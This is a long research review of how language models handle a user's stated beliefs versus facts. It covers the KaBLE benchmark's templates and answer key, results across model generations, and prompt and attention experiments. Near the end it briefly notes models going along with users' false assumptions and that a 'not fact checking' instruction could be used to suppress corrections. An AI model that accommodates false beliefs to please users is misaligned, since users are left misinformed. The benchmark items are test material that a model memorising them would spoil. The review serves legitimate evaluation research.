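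The argument from the mismatch depends on treating small probabilities as zero. The listener's formula gives a state zero probability, whatever its prior, if the speaker would never say M in it, so a listener that still considers that state possible is inconsistent with the speaker. But the models rarely give exactly zero. Claude Haiku 5.5, as speaker in s3, gave M a probability of 0.07. The researchers classify this as "would not say it" because the model gives similarly small probabilities to statements that are plainly wrong in other states. This correction is sensible, but the argument depends heavily on it. If 0.07 is a real preference, the mismatch becomes a question of degree. With Haiku's own speaker probabilities for M and all 12 states equally likely, the formula gives s3 a probability of about 0.09. As a listener, Haiku gave it 0.15. A higher prior for s3 would close that gap,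 but the same prior would also have to fit the other three statements, and the models' listener answers were inconsistent with their speaker answers on some of those too.

We also don't know how closely people's judgments as speakers and listeners would match. The researchers compare the models' ranking of the three sentences with human rankings from other studies, but they have no human ratings for the speaker and listener tasks. People are often more lenient about what others might mean than about what they would say themselves. If human listeners also accept M in states where they would not say it, the mismatch would not distinguish the models from people.

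The evidence about rules is hard to interpret because the rule itself is about speakers. "Sincere assertion implies belief" describes what Ada commits herself to by asserting p. A model that states this rule, notes that Ada denies believing p and rejects the sentence has briefly given Moore's own explanation. The study shows that the models don't write out the longer calculation, which would work through every state Ada might be in. It gives less support to the claim that the speaker plays no part in their reasoning.

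Some of the behaviour does look like the result of a fixed rule. In the walkway case, Haiku invoked the rule in every chain of thought and rejected the sentence in about half of them, although the sentence is acceptable by the researchers' standard. But that standard relies on the justification norm, while Haiku as a speaker followed the belief norm, under which M is wrong in s3. So Haiku's acceptances, rather than its rejections, are inconsistent with its behaviour as a speaker.

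The chains of thought are incomplete evidence, and they exist only when the model writes them. Without a chain of thought, the models still distinguished words that Robin asserted from words that Robin only read aloud, and reading aloud raised acceptance of the Moorean sentence by 40 points. No recalled rule appears in the output to explain this difference.

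## Belief, knowledge and fact in the KaBLE benchmark

A direct way to test whether a model separates a belief from the facts is to state the belief and then ask about it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built the KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) benchmark from such questions. They released results for 15 models as a preprint in October 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their larger study of 24 models in November 2025. The well-known failure on first-person belief confirmation comes from one of KaBLE's 13 tasks, and the other twelve help in judging its significance.

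### True sentences and their false twins

KaBLE starts from 1,000 English sentences in ten subjects, including history, literature, mathematics and medicine. Half of the sentences are true and half are false. According to Dolan (2025), *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, the researchers checked the true sentences against sources such as Britannica and NASA, then altered key details in them to make the false ones. In one false sentence, given in Nguyen and Salim (2026), *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Pope Urban III calls the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. In fact, Urban II called it, and the Holy Land was under Muslim rule.

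The two versions share a subject, a length and most of their words, so a gap between a model's scores on them probably comes from whether the sentence is true. However, some false sentences are more believable than others. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but hardly anybody thinks that Buddhists ruled medieval Jerusalem, and a model might reasonably doubt that a user who writes the second claim means it. An average over all 500 false sentences can't show whether such doubt affects the scores.

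The researchers put every sentence into 13 question templates, producing 13,000 questions with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The table lists the templates with the answers that Suzgun and colleagues accept. KaBLE's third-person questions are about James and Mary, but here Ada replaces James. In the "p is true" column, p stands for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and in the "p is false" column, it stands for "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

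| Task | Question | Accepted if p is true | Accepted if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fact verification | Is it true that p? | Yes | No, Undeterminable |
| Verification of an assertion | p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None fixed |
| Verification of first-person knowledge | I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None fixed |
| Verification of first-person belief | I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No, Undeterminable |
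| Confirmation of first-person belief | I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| Second-guessing a first-person belief | I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | Yes, Undeterminable | Yes, Undeterminable |
| Confirmation of third-person belief (James) | Ada believes that p. Does Ada believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation of third-person belief (Mary) | Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
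| Attribution of belief (James) | Ada believes that p. Mary does not believe that p. Does Ada believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution of belief (Mary) | Mary believes that p. Ada does not believe that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| Verification of nested knowledge | Ada knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None fixed |
| Confirmation of nested knowledge | Ada knows that Mary knows that p. Does Mary know that p? | Yes | None fixed |
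| Awareness of nested knowledge | Ada knows that Mary knows that p. Does Ada know that p? | Yes, Undeterminable | None fixed |

In the running example, the third-person confirmation question is "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Does Ada believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" Only "Yes" counts as correct.

### Questions without a right answer

Five tasks have no fixed answer when p is false. These are exactly the tasks whose opening sentence commits the speaker to p, either by asserting it or by using "know". Suppose a user writes "I know that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" Because "know" is factive, the first sentence is false. A model could treat that sentence as a premise and answer "Yes", or go by the facts and answer "No". It could also object that the user can't know this, but none of the three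 answer options fits that reply well.

Nested knowledge raises the same difficulty. Suppose that in a story Ada knows that Mary knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Within the story, Mary knows it, but in reality neither of them can, because it is false. Accepting only one answer would mean judging by either the story or reality, and Suzgun and colleagues do not presume a definitive answer.

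This choice is defensible, but it leaves 2,500 of the 13,000 questions unscored. A model that answered "Yes" to everything would get 9,500 of the other 10,500 right, or about 90%. It would lose marks only on the false sentences in "Is it true that p?" and "I believe that p. Is it true that p?". "No" is never the only accepted answer to a question. The attribution tasks, for example, ask whether Ada believes p but never whether Mary, who doesn't, believes it, so a model could ignore Mary and still get full marks. An overall KaBLE average is therefore not very informative about a model, and the results need to be read task by task.

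The best-known finding survives this problem. In belief confirmation "Yes" is right every time, and models lose marks by answering something else.

### The first results, October 2024

The preprint covered models of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generation. On average, they scored 85.7% in scenarios with true statements. They confirmed a user's true belief 92.1% of the time on average, but a false one only 54.4% of the time. When James or Mary held the false belief, they confirmed it 80.7% of the time. At these rates, the average model would fail to acknowledge a user's stated belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia nearly half the time, but would fail to acknowledge the same belief about a fifth of the time if Ada held it.

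These are large failures on a task that requires no knowledge of the world, since the opening sentence contains the answer. Suzgun and colleagues also noticed that models had trouble with statements about newly emerging facts, where they relied on outdated knowledge instead of acknowledging the stated belief. This suggests that models fail when p conflicts with what they have learned, whether or not p is true. A model may therefore fail to acknowledge a user's belief in a recent fact, just as it may fail to acknowledge a user's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

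### The journal results, November 2025

The journal study covered 24 models and classed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models as newer. The older models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. The newer ones included OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1. The most recent of these date from early 2025. The averages below come from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the press release for the paper.

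| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Fall from true to false first-person beliefs | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Fall from true to false third-person beliefs | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Newer models almost closed the third-person gap but hardly narrowed the first-person one. Dolan reports that their accuracy on false beliefs was 95% when a third person held the belief and 62.6% when the user did. The release describes the first-person gap as "34.3% less likely", which could mean percentage points or a relative fall. Given the 62.6% figure, accuracy on the user's true beliefs would be about 97% on the first reading and 95% on the second, so the ambiguity makes little difference.

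The paper and its press release share a title that is too broad for these results. A model that scores 95% on "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Does Ada believe that…?" can distinguish a belief from a fact, at least in this simple form. But most of the newer models don't reliably apply the distinction to the person they are talking to.

The newer models vary widely around their average. Tested on 500 sentences of each kind, GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of true first-person beliefs but 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 94.2% of false beliefs. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to how it will do.

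R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, the paper's senior author, called it surprising that reasoning models still had trouble telling beliefs from facts, since people might expect more careful reasoning to help. Reasoning models are good at checking facts, however. OpenAI's o1 correctly judged 98.2% of false statements and 94.4% of true ones, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 got under 50% of false statements and nearly 90% of true ones right.

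Adding the word "really" to the question also lowered the scores. When asked "Do I really believe that p?", Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 94.2% to 63.6% on false beliefs. KaBLE accepts both "Yes" and "Undeterminable" here, so the model must have answered "No" to more than a third of these questions, unless some of its replies were unreadable. Dolan takes the drop as a sign of superficial pattern matching, which is possible, but "really" does change the question. Someone who asks "Do I really believe that Sydney is the capital?" may be inviting the listener to talk them out of it, and "Undeterminable" is a fair response. "No" is harder to defend, since the model's only evidence about the user's mind is their statement that they do believe it.

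### What the knowledge tasks measure

Suzgun and colleagues report that models verified statements more accurately when a cue such as "I know" introduced them (92.1%) than when there was no such cue (85.7%). They infer that models rely too heavily on surface wording to decide what is true. The scoring makes this hard to establish, because for "I know that p. Is it true that p?" it counts only true sentences, so a model that accepts whatever the user claims to know is never marked wrong. Relying on the word "know" is also not necessarily shallow, since the verb is factive, meaning that only true things can be known. False claims such as "I know that Sydney is the capital of Australia" would distinguish good understanding from gullibility, but KaBLE has no fixed answer for them.

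The researchers' further conclusion, that models lack a robust grasp of the factivity of "know", therefore depends a good deal on how models responded to the unscored questions and explained their answers. In Dolan's account, models rarely pointed out that a user cannot know something false. Instead, they tried to verify the statement or rejected it without mentioning the problem with "know". This is reasonable evidence that models don't volunteer the point, but weaker evidence that they couldn't make it if asked directly whether a person can know a falsehood.

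The nested tasks vary in difficulty. An example is "Ada knows that Mary knows that p", where p is "Canberra is the capital". Since knowledge implies truth, Ada's knowledge implies that Mary knows p. Applying the same rule to Mary's knowledge shows that p is true. Some models did well when asked whether Mary knows p, but accuracy fell considerably when the question was whether p is true or whether Ada knows p.

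On the possible-worlds account, the question about Ada also has a definite answer, "Yes". In every world compatible with what Ada knows, Mary knows that Canberra is the capital. Canberra must then be the capital in each of those worlds, which is what it takes for Ada to know it. KaBLE nevertheless accepts both "Yes" and "Undeterminable". This makes sense for real people, who do not always draw the consequences of what they know, but it also makes the question easier, because only "No" is wrong.

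Scores on these tasks varied between models, with Gemini 2 Flash among the better ones. Models did not always give consistent reasons for correct answers. Sometimes a model argued that knowledge implies truth, and sometimes it dismissed what Ada and Mary know as irrelevant. A model that ignores both women can still answer "Is it true that Canberra is the capital?" correctly by recalling the capital, so a correct "Yes" is poor evidence that a model has followed the chain of knowledge.

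### Scores for later models

Nguyen and Salim ran the first-person belief tasks on ten open-weight models in 2026, including four sizes of Qwen 3.5. They used KaBLE's 1,000 sentences and nearly the same prompt. The table gives the percentages of true and of false beliefs that each model confirmed when "Yes" was the first answer option. The last column shows accuracy on "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", averaged over true and false sentences. The right answer for the false sentences is "No".

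| Model | True beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 85.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 87.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 89.6 |

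Llama 3.3 70B is in both studies, and its 93% here is close to the 94.2% in the journal results, which suggests that the measurement is stable. The weakness persists in newer models. Three of the four Qwen models confirmed about a third of false beliefs or fewer, well below GPT-4o's rate.

Models that check facts well are not consistently more willing to acknowledge false beliefs. Gemma 3 4B is among the worst at verification but confirmed 79% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B is among the best and confirmed 33%. Llama 3.3 70B did well on both, so a model can do both. Larger models are not consistently better either. The 27B Qwen model did far better than the 35B-A3B, although the 35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

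Since "Yes" was always the first option in the original test, a model biased toward option (A) would have scored well. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to second and third place. This affected some models' scores; Gemma 3 4B's score on false beliefs, for example, fell from 79% to 60% when "Yes" came second. But every model confirmed true beliefs more often than false ones in all three positions, so the order of the options does not explain the gap.

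All ten models have downloadable weights, and neither study covers the commercial models that lead the field in late 2026. Nguyen and Salim also capped each reply at 512 tokens, so the Qwen scores may not show what those models do when they can reason at length. However, R1 scored 14.4%, so more reasoning might not help.

### How experts and the press described the failure

Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* that a system should first register the speaker's state of mind and then, if appropriate, check the fact. This is sound advice, and one reply can do both: "You believe that Sydney is the capital, but it's Canberra." KaBLE records only a model's final choice, so a helpful correction that ends in "No" gets no credit. Josep Curto of the Open University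 of Catalonia stressed the relevance to therapy and legal advice, where professionals have to reason about what a client believes even when the client is wrong.

Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher in computational linguistics at the Autonomous University of Madrid, said that all the models systematically fail to recognise false first-person beliefs, with drastic drops in accuracy. "Drastic" is a fair description of R1's drop, but Llama 3.3 70B missed only about one false belief in seventeen. Haya Coll also linked the result to the argument in an OpenAI study that models make things up because evaluations reward confident answers. The link seems weak, because in belief confirmation the models usually have the facts right. Their mistake is to answer a question about the user with a fact about the world.

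Zou gives an example that is more conversational than the benchmark. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks "What fraction of our brain do I believe is being used?" By Zou's account, ChatGPT will not acknowledge the belief, asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth. This illustrates how the failure might look outside a multiple-choice test, though a single example can't show how often it happens.

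The summary in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* gets the failure backwards. It says that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", and that this matters in mental health care because challenging a patient's false beliefs can be crucial. The press release printed below it says that the models failed to *acknowledge* false beliefs, "factually correcting the user" instead. The press release matches the task definition. When the prompt is "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?", the only accepted answer is "Yes". A model that corrects the user by replying "No, the capital is Canberra" scores zero, while a "Yes" that never mentions Canberra gets full marks.

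Science Media Centre Spain makes a subtler error in its own summary by writing that models "found it difficult to distinguish between true and false beliefs" after "I believe that". The accepted answer is the same for true and false beliefs, so the task doesn't require that distinction. Models lose marks because they make it anyway, answering "Yes" to a user who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital and "No" to one who believes that Sydney is. A developer who relied on either summary might train a model to challenge its users more, which would probably lower its score on this task.

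One KaBLE task, "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", comes closer to measuring whether a model corrects a user's false belief. The ten models that Nguyen and Salim tested averaged about 80% on it. But the task only measures whether a model gives the right verdict when a user asks for one. KaBLE has no template for a user who says "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" and moves on to booking a flight without asking whether that is true.

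## Why models deny that a user holds a false belief

A model might answer "No" to "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" for several reasons. It may be unable to represent that a user holds a belief that conflicts with what it has learned. It may be able to represent the belief but answer whether Sydney is the capital instead. Or the prompt may be ambiguous, so that "No" is a fair answer under a reading other than the one KaBLE is meant to test.

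These explanations lead to different predictions. If models lack the ability, an extra line of instruction should not help much. If they are answering a question about geography instead of one about belief, their errors should depend on whether the geographical claim is true, and should become rarer when the prompt tells them to ignore that. If the prompt is ambiguous, a clearer one should remove the errors, and people should make the same mistake with the ambiguous one. Nguyen and Salim tested the first two predictions and part of the third on ten open-weight models, using KaBLE's 500 true and 500 false sentences.

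### Eighteen ways to state a belief

KaBLE uses only the verb "believe". Nguyen and Salim tested 18 expressions in the form "I ___ that p. Do I ___ that p?", so the right answer was always "Yes". Four express a positive belief ("believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain"), and seven express confidence ("am confident", and "am X% confident" for X from 0 to 100 in steps of 20). Three give a source ("vaguely remember", "was told", "read online"), and four are negative ("don't believe", "don't think", "don't suppose", "seriously doubt"). Each model answered 18,000 questions. The gap is a model's accuracy on true claims minus its accuracy on false ones.

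Averaged over the ten models, the gap was +50 points for "vaguely remember", +49 for "am certain" and +28 for "believe". For "seriously doubt" it was −14.7, so models acknowledged doubts about false claims more often than doubts about true ones. Only the negative expressions closed or reversed the gap.

The reversal is a clue to what the models are judging. Suppose Ada writes "I seriously doubt that Sydney is the capital. Do I seriously doubt that Sydney is the capital?" A model that judged only whether Sydney is the capital would answer "No", which is wrong. A model that judged whether Ada is right would answer "Yes", which is correct, but for the wrong reason. Models confirmed 69.1% of doubts about false claims and 54.4% of doubts about true ones, so many of them seem to judge whether the user is right. With "I believe", the user is right exactly when the claim is true, so the original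 KaBLE task can't distinguish the two judgments.

The largest gap is also the least secure because "remember" is normally a factive verb. People who say that Ada remembers that Sydney was the capital assume that it was. "Vaguely" weakens this assumption, and people do say that they vaguely remember things that turn out to be wrong. Still, a strict reader could say that Ada cannot remember a falsehood, so "No" would be defensible. KaBLE doesn't set a correct answer for "I know that p" when p is false, and arguably "I vaguely remember that p" should be treated the same way. This objection doesn't apply to "was told", because somebody can tell Ada that Sydney is the capital even though it isn't.

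The five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims, and usually over 90%, at every stated confidence from 0% to 80%. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while their accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5. A likely reason is that a user who claims to be 100% confident of a falsehood is plainly wrong and invites a correction, while one who is 80% confident has left room for error. Grammar is a less likely cause. The published template puts the confidence expression unchanged into both slots, which would produce "Do I am 100% confident that…?", but the 80% question has the same flaw and caused no such fall.

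### What the models write before they answer

Most of the models' replies included some reasoning. Nguyen and Salim sampled 9,000 replies, 50 for each combination of model and expression, half of them about false claims. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, label each reply by its main strategy. To check the labels, they labeled 200 other replies by hand and agreed with the model on 82.5%. Agreement was also high on whether a reply checked the facts, which is the most important label.

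| Strategy | Share of replies | What such a reply does with the Sydney question |
|---|---|---|
| Factual verification | 42.9% | Checks whether Sydney is the capital and judges the user's belief by the result |
| Logical affirmation | 28.6% | Works out from the wording that the question matches the statement |
| Direct repetition | 16.8% | Notes that the question repeats what the user said |
| No reasoning | 9.4% | Gives an answer with little or no explanation |
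| Subjectivity deflection | 2.1% | Treats the belief as a personal matter and answers "Undeterminable" |

On false claims, replies that checked the facts were right 25.1% of the time, and the other replies were right 75.8% of the time. The difference was much smaller on true claims, as one would expect, since a model that checks whether Canberra is the capital, instead of whether the user believes it is, still correctly answers "Yes". Replies that did not check the facts scored about the same on true and false claims, so the gap in accuracy between true and false claims comes almost entirely from fact-checking. Fact-checking does not explain every error, because about a quarter of the other replies to false claims were also wrong.

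Models sometimes misstate the question in their reasoning. When Gemma 3 12B received the false sentence about the First Crusade with "suppose", it began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then listed the historical errors and chose "No". This is about as direct as chain-of-thought evidence gets, though a chain of thought is only a partial record of the computation. The researchers also point out that the comparison between 25.1% and 75.8% could be confounded, because some feature of the prompt, such as a glaring error in the claim, might cause both the fact-checking and the wrong answer. Showing that fact-checking causes the wrong answers requires changing how much of it the models do.

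### Requiring, permitting and forbidding fact-checking

Nguyen and Salim added one of three sentences to the end of the prompt. The first required fact-checking, the second allowed it, and the third said the model's job was "not fact checking" but answering the question about the user's stated belief. They tested all ten models on seven expressions. The table gives average accuracy on false claims; the first row averages "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

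| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive belief (four verbs) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

In every row, requiring fact-checking lowered accuracy and forbidding it raised accuracy. For the positive belief verbs, forbidding it also raised accuracy on true claims, from 86.2% to 94.5%, but the gap between true and false claims shrank from about 38 points to about 14. "Vaguely remember" gained a lot but stayed lowest, which fits the suspicion that "No" is sometimes a reasonable answer for that verb.

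An earlier workshop version, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, reports the same pattern for nine models. Forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. Models checked the facts in 38.5% of their chains of thought, and doing so cut accuracy on false claims by 49.8%. The averages in the two versions may not cover the same expressions, so the difference between 88% here and 80.7% in the later version does not mean much.

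The best evidence that models can represent a false belief comes from changing the prompt given to a single model. With "I believe", Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33% of false beliefs by default and 96% when the prompt forbade fact-checking. Qwen 3.5 9B went from 35% to 87%, and four of the larger models reached 100%. Such a large gain from one sentence suggests that the models already had the ability. The newer models in KaBLE also confirmed 95% of false beliefs when the believer was James or Mary. Reading a belief off the prompt is much easier than inferring one from a story, where, as Trott and colleagues note, small changes can make models fail. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces how models keep belief and reality apart internally.

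Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, is a partial exception. It confirmed only 41% of *true* beliefs phrased with "I believe", so a tendency to correct falsehoods cannot be its main problem. Forbidding fact-checking raised its score on false beliefs from 25% to 66%, but the model still failed to acknowledge a third of them. Lack of ability may explain much of the failure in a model this size.

The argument for the other models also has a gap. "Yes" is the right answer to every question, so any instruction that makes a model more agreeable will appear to improve its accuracy. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to other positions in the list of options and the gains persisted, which rules out a preference for option (A) but not for the word "Yes". A few questions with the answer "No" would settle this, such as "I believe that Canberra is the capital. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital?" The researchers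 suggest a similar test for future work, using the question "Do I *not* believe that p?" A bias toward "Yes" would not explain why the models' errors follow the facts, but it could account for some of the rise from 48.3% to 80.7%.

### Attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for the confusion inside the models. They measured what share of the model's attention at the last token of the prompt fell on the tokens of the claim ("Sydney is the capital of Australia", which appears twice in the prompt). They averaged this share over all layers and all attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within a layer.

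When the claim was false, all ten models attended to it more before incorrect answers than before correct ones. The difference was statistically significant in all but Llama 3.2 3B, and it remained after controlling for the claim's length. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the claim's share of attention was 3.8% before correct answers and 7.1% before incorrect ones.

To find out whether the attention causes the errors, they reduced it. A model computes a score s for how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The researchers added a negative constant α to the score whenever a token of the reply attended to a token of the claim:

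new weight ∝ exp(s + α) = exp(α) × exp(s).

With α = −2, exp(α) is about 0.14, so each claim token keeps roughly a seventh of its previous weight before the shares are rescaled. The rest of the prompt is unchanged. For each model, they chose the best of four values of α on 50 questions of each kind and reported results on the other 450.

The experiment also needed a control, because an intervention that pushed the model toward "Yes" would raise its score even if the model understood the question no better. The control was KaBLE's verification task, "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", where the right answer for a false p is "No". If the intervention merely produced more "Yes" answers, accuracy on false claims in this task would fall.

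The intervention worked in Llama 3.1 8B, raising confirmation of false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy on false claims in the control task fell from 83% to 80%. Some of the gain could still come from a bias toward answering "Yes", but the 3-point drop is small compared with the 12-point rise. In Qwen 3.5 9B, average confirmation accuracy went from 63.2% to 64.1%, which is within the margin of error. Seven other models changed by a point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse at both tasks.

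Three of the models that barely changed were already near 95% or above and had little room to improve. But Qwen 3.5 4B stayed at about 58%, and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B stayed at about 64%, although its attention differed more between right and wrong answers than any other model's. In these two models, attention to the claim while writing the reply may be a result of fact-checking rather than a cause of the error. Or the intervention may have come too late. It left the prompt tokens free to attend to one another, so the question's tokens could already have encoded that the claim is false before the reply began. The experiment therefore shows that attention to the claim contributes to the error in one model, but provides little evidence about the mechanism in the other nine.

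### Is the question ambiguous?

When Ada uses "I believe" parenthetically, as a hedge, she makes a weakened assertion that Sydney is the capital (Freitag, 2022, *The Intransparency of Parentheticalism*).

That explains why a model might mention Canberra, but not why it would answer "No". Simons compares two ways to respond when someone answers a question by reporting another person's opinion. Suppose Ben asks where the parliament is and hears "Ada thinks it's in Sydney". He can reply "But it isn't", which rejects the suggested location but not the report about Ada, or "No, she doesn't", which denies the report. Simons concludes that speakers commit themselves to the attribution even when the embedded clause is their main point. So when Ada uses "I believe" as a hedge, she is still telling the model that she believes it. If the model answers "No" to "Do I believe it?", it contradicts her about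 something she knows better than it does.

The hedging use of "I think" also doesn't carry over to the question "Do I think...?" Someone who asks "Do you think Sydney is the capital?" usually wants to know about Sydney and is using the listener's opinion as a source. "Do I think Sydney is the capital?" can't work that way, because speakers who want information have no use for their own opinion. A model that has learned to treat "Do you think that p?" as a question about p might wrongly treat "Do I think that p?" the same way, even though the only sensible reading is as a question about the speaker's belief.

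A more interesting defence of the fact-checking models draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of how people know their own beliefs. In a passage from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), quoted by Gertler (2011) in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Evans says that when someone asks whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if they had asked whether there will be one. He thinks about the state of the world rather than searching his mind for a stored opinion, and his conclusion answers both questions. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because someone who tries to look at the belief ends up looking through it at the world. Freitag, who uses "transparency" for the hedging use of "I believe", warns that its relation to Evans's observation is not straightforward. Hedging concerns what a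 speaker conveys, whereas Evans's point concerns how people find out what they believe.

If Evans is right, Ada can answer "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital?" by asking herself whether Sydney is the capital. The models appear to do the same, but the method works only when the person who considers the facts is the person whose belief is in question. When Ada concludes that Sydney is the capital, she learns that she believes it. When a model concludes that Canberra is the capital, this shows at most something about the model's own view. *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* raises the difficulty that Evans, having concluded that there will be a third world war, still has to get from there to "I believe that there will be". He can safely take that step because the conclusion is his own. The models take the step from their own conclusion but attribute the resulting belief to Ada.

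Evans's observation may still help explain why the failure is so much worse in the first person. People who write "Do I believe that…?" are often deliberating, and the text that follows usually discusses the facts. People don't deliberate this way about what James believes. A model trained on such text could learn to continue first-person questions with facts and third-person questions with what the prompt says about the person. This is a guess, and testing it would require looking at how the training data continue the two kinds of question. If it is right, the model denies the user's belief because it has learned to answer whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it.

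Nguyen and Salim's instructions also provide some evidence on ambiguity, though the researchers did not design them to test it. All three refer to "the given question about the user's stated belief", so even the version that permits fact-checking states what the question is about. That version raised accuracy on false claims for the positive belief verbs by only 8.5 points. If ambiguity were the only problem, it should have helped more. This is not a clean test, because the instruction also mentions fact-checking and may have encouraged it.

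### Children and the missing adults

The best check on ambiguity would be to ask people, but Nguyen and Salim tested no human participants. If many adults answered "No" or "Undeterminable" to "I believe that Sydney is the capital. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital?", the models' answers would look much less strange. Most adults would presumably answer "Yes". Their answers are harder to guess for "vaguely remember" and "am 100% confident", so a human baseline would be especially useful for those expressions.

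The closest human comparison is with children under four, who often reject a sentence such as "John thinks that giraffes have stripes" because giraffes don't have stripes. Earlier researchers blamed an immature understanding of other minds, or of the grammar and meaning of "think". In *"Think" Pragmatically*, Lewis, Hacquard and Lidz (2017) argue that the children understand the sentence but mistake its point. Adults often use "think" to talk about the world, as in "I think the stove is still hot", and children have trouble telling whether the speaker is talking about the stove or about somebody's ideas about it. When the context emphasised beliefs, the children judged the sentences better, and the pattern of their answers showed that they knew the literal meaning.

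The debate about the children resembles the debate about the models, and a cue that directs attention to beliefs helps in both cases. But children reject reports about John's beliefs, whereas newer models handle third-person reports well and fail on reports of the user's beliefs. The errors may also have different causes, since the children have not been through anything like instruction tuning. Still, the study shows that a speaker can understand "think" but judge a belief report by whether the belief is true.

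### Acknowledging and correcting in the same reply

KaBLE records only the letter a model chooses, so some of the "No" answers may come from models that would have both acknowledged Ada's belief and corrected it if they could reply freely. The forced choice could therefore make models look worse at recognizing beliefs than they are. About a quarter of the fact-checking replies to false claims ended in "Yes", so a model can check the claim and still acknowledge the belief.

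Two observations suggest that the answer format doesn't fully explain the denials. Nothing in the First Crusade reply suggests that the model would have acknowledged the user's belief if the options had allowed it. And one of KaBLE's researchers, quoted by Dolan, says that a model might tell a user who believes the 10% myth, "you don't really believe that humans use 10% of the brain". This is a denial in free text, but the evidence is anecdotal.

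Scoring free-text replies would answer the question, and methods already exist for part of this. *MedRedFlag* (2026) takes patients' questions that rest on false assumptions and asks models to reply as a medical assistant would. GPT-5 then scores each false assumption 1 if the reply clearly addresses it and 0 if not, and lists the sentences that justify the score. A study of belief confirmation would need a second score for whether the reply recognises that the user holds the assumption. With both scores, "You believe it's Sydney, but it's Canberra" would get full marks, while "No, the capital is Canberra" and "Yes, you do" would each get half.

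Nguyen and Salim write that confirming a stated belief and correcting a false one are both desirable and can conflict on the same input. In free text, a model can mostly avoid the conflict by doing both in one sentence, but the conflict returns when a developer has to choose a default. In note-taking, brainstorming or emotional support, a user may want the model to keep track of what they said without correcting it every time. Someone about to book a flight to Sydney to see the parliament needs to be told that it is in Canberra. A developer who added "your job is not fact checking" to every prompt would improve the model's KaBLE score but lose such corrections, and Nguyen and Salim warn that others could use the instruction deliberately to suppress them. Models also make the opposite error of going along with a user's false assumptions. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins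 and Jurafsky, 2026) offers an explanation for why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. A fix that makes models more accepting in general could make that problem worse.

### Larger models and longer conversations

The evidence suggests that most of the ten models can represent the user's belief but answer whether the user is right instead. Their errors depend on whether the claim is true, reverse when the user expresses doubt, and become much rarer when the prompt forbids fact-checking. Ambiguity probably contributes to the errors for a few expressions, and lack of ability probably contributes for the smallest model.

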